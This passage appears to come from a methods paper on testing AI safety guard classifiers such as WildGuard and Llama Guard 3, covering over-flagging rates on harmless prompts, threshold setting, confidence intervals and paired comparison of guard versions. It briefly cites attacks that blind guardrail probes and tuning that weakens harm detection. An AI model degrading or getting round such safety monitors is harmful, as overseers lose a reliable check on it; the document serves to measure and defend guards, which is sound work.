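Ordinary and hard harmless requests need separate rows because guards flag them at very different rates. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that WildGuard, which caught all 100 of their plain harmful requests, flagged 13% of the ordinary harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 78% of the hard ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the ordinary harmless prompts and 10% of the hard ones. The framed requests should include fiction, teaching and professional work, with harmful and harmless examples of each, so that a guard can't infer the label from the frame.

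The developer should fix the threshold before running the test and report it, along with the number of verdicts that are neither "allow" nor "block". If the developer retrained the guard, the report also needs recall at a matched false positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* applies a strict version of this test to attacks on probes. It counts an attack as blinding a probe to a type of harm only if recall drops by at least 10 points both at the old threshold and at a threshold reset using stored harmless prompts. The same rule would identify tuning that reduced a guard's ability to detect harm.

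Each rate also needs a confidence interval. *BioFirewall* has only 362 harmless records, so about four of them determine its 1% threshold. With four flags out of 362, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.8%. Recall is just as unstable near that threshold. The gate catches 72% of hazardous records at a 1% false positive rate and 92% at 1.5%, and the two thresholds differ by only one or two flagged harmless records.

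For the change itself, the developer should run both versions on the same items and compare them item by item. If $b$ is the number of harmful requests that only the old guard catches, $c$ the number that only the new one catches, and $n$ the total, then the drop in recall and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old guard catches 280 of 400 framed harmful requests and the new one catches 260, with 30 caught only by the old guard ($b$) and 10 only by the new one ($c$). Recall drops by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8. If the developer treated the two results as coming from separate samples, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 11.5, and the drop could be mistaken for chance. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* already uses a paired test (McNemar's) to compare task outcomes.

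Karne's results for Llama Guard 3 are already close to this form, although that retraining was meant to catch more harmful requests. In the version with the best compromise, recall on held-out indirect requests rose from 5% to 90%. The false positive rate fell from 1.9% to 1.0% on ordinary prompts, but rose from 0.5% to 0.8% on the same prompts in indirect wording and from 1.6% to 13.3% on safe XSTest questions. To complete the report, Karne would need to add recall on bluntly worded requests and an interval for each figure.
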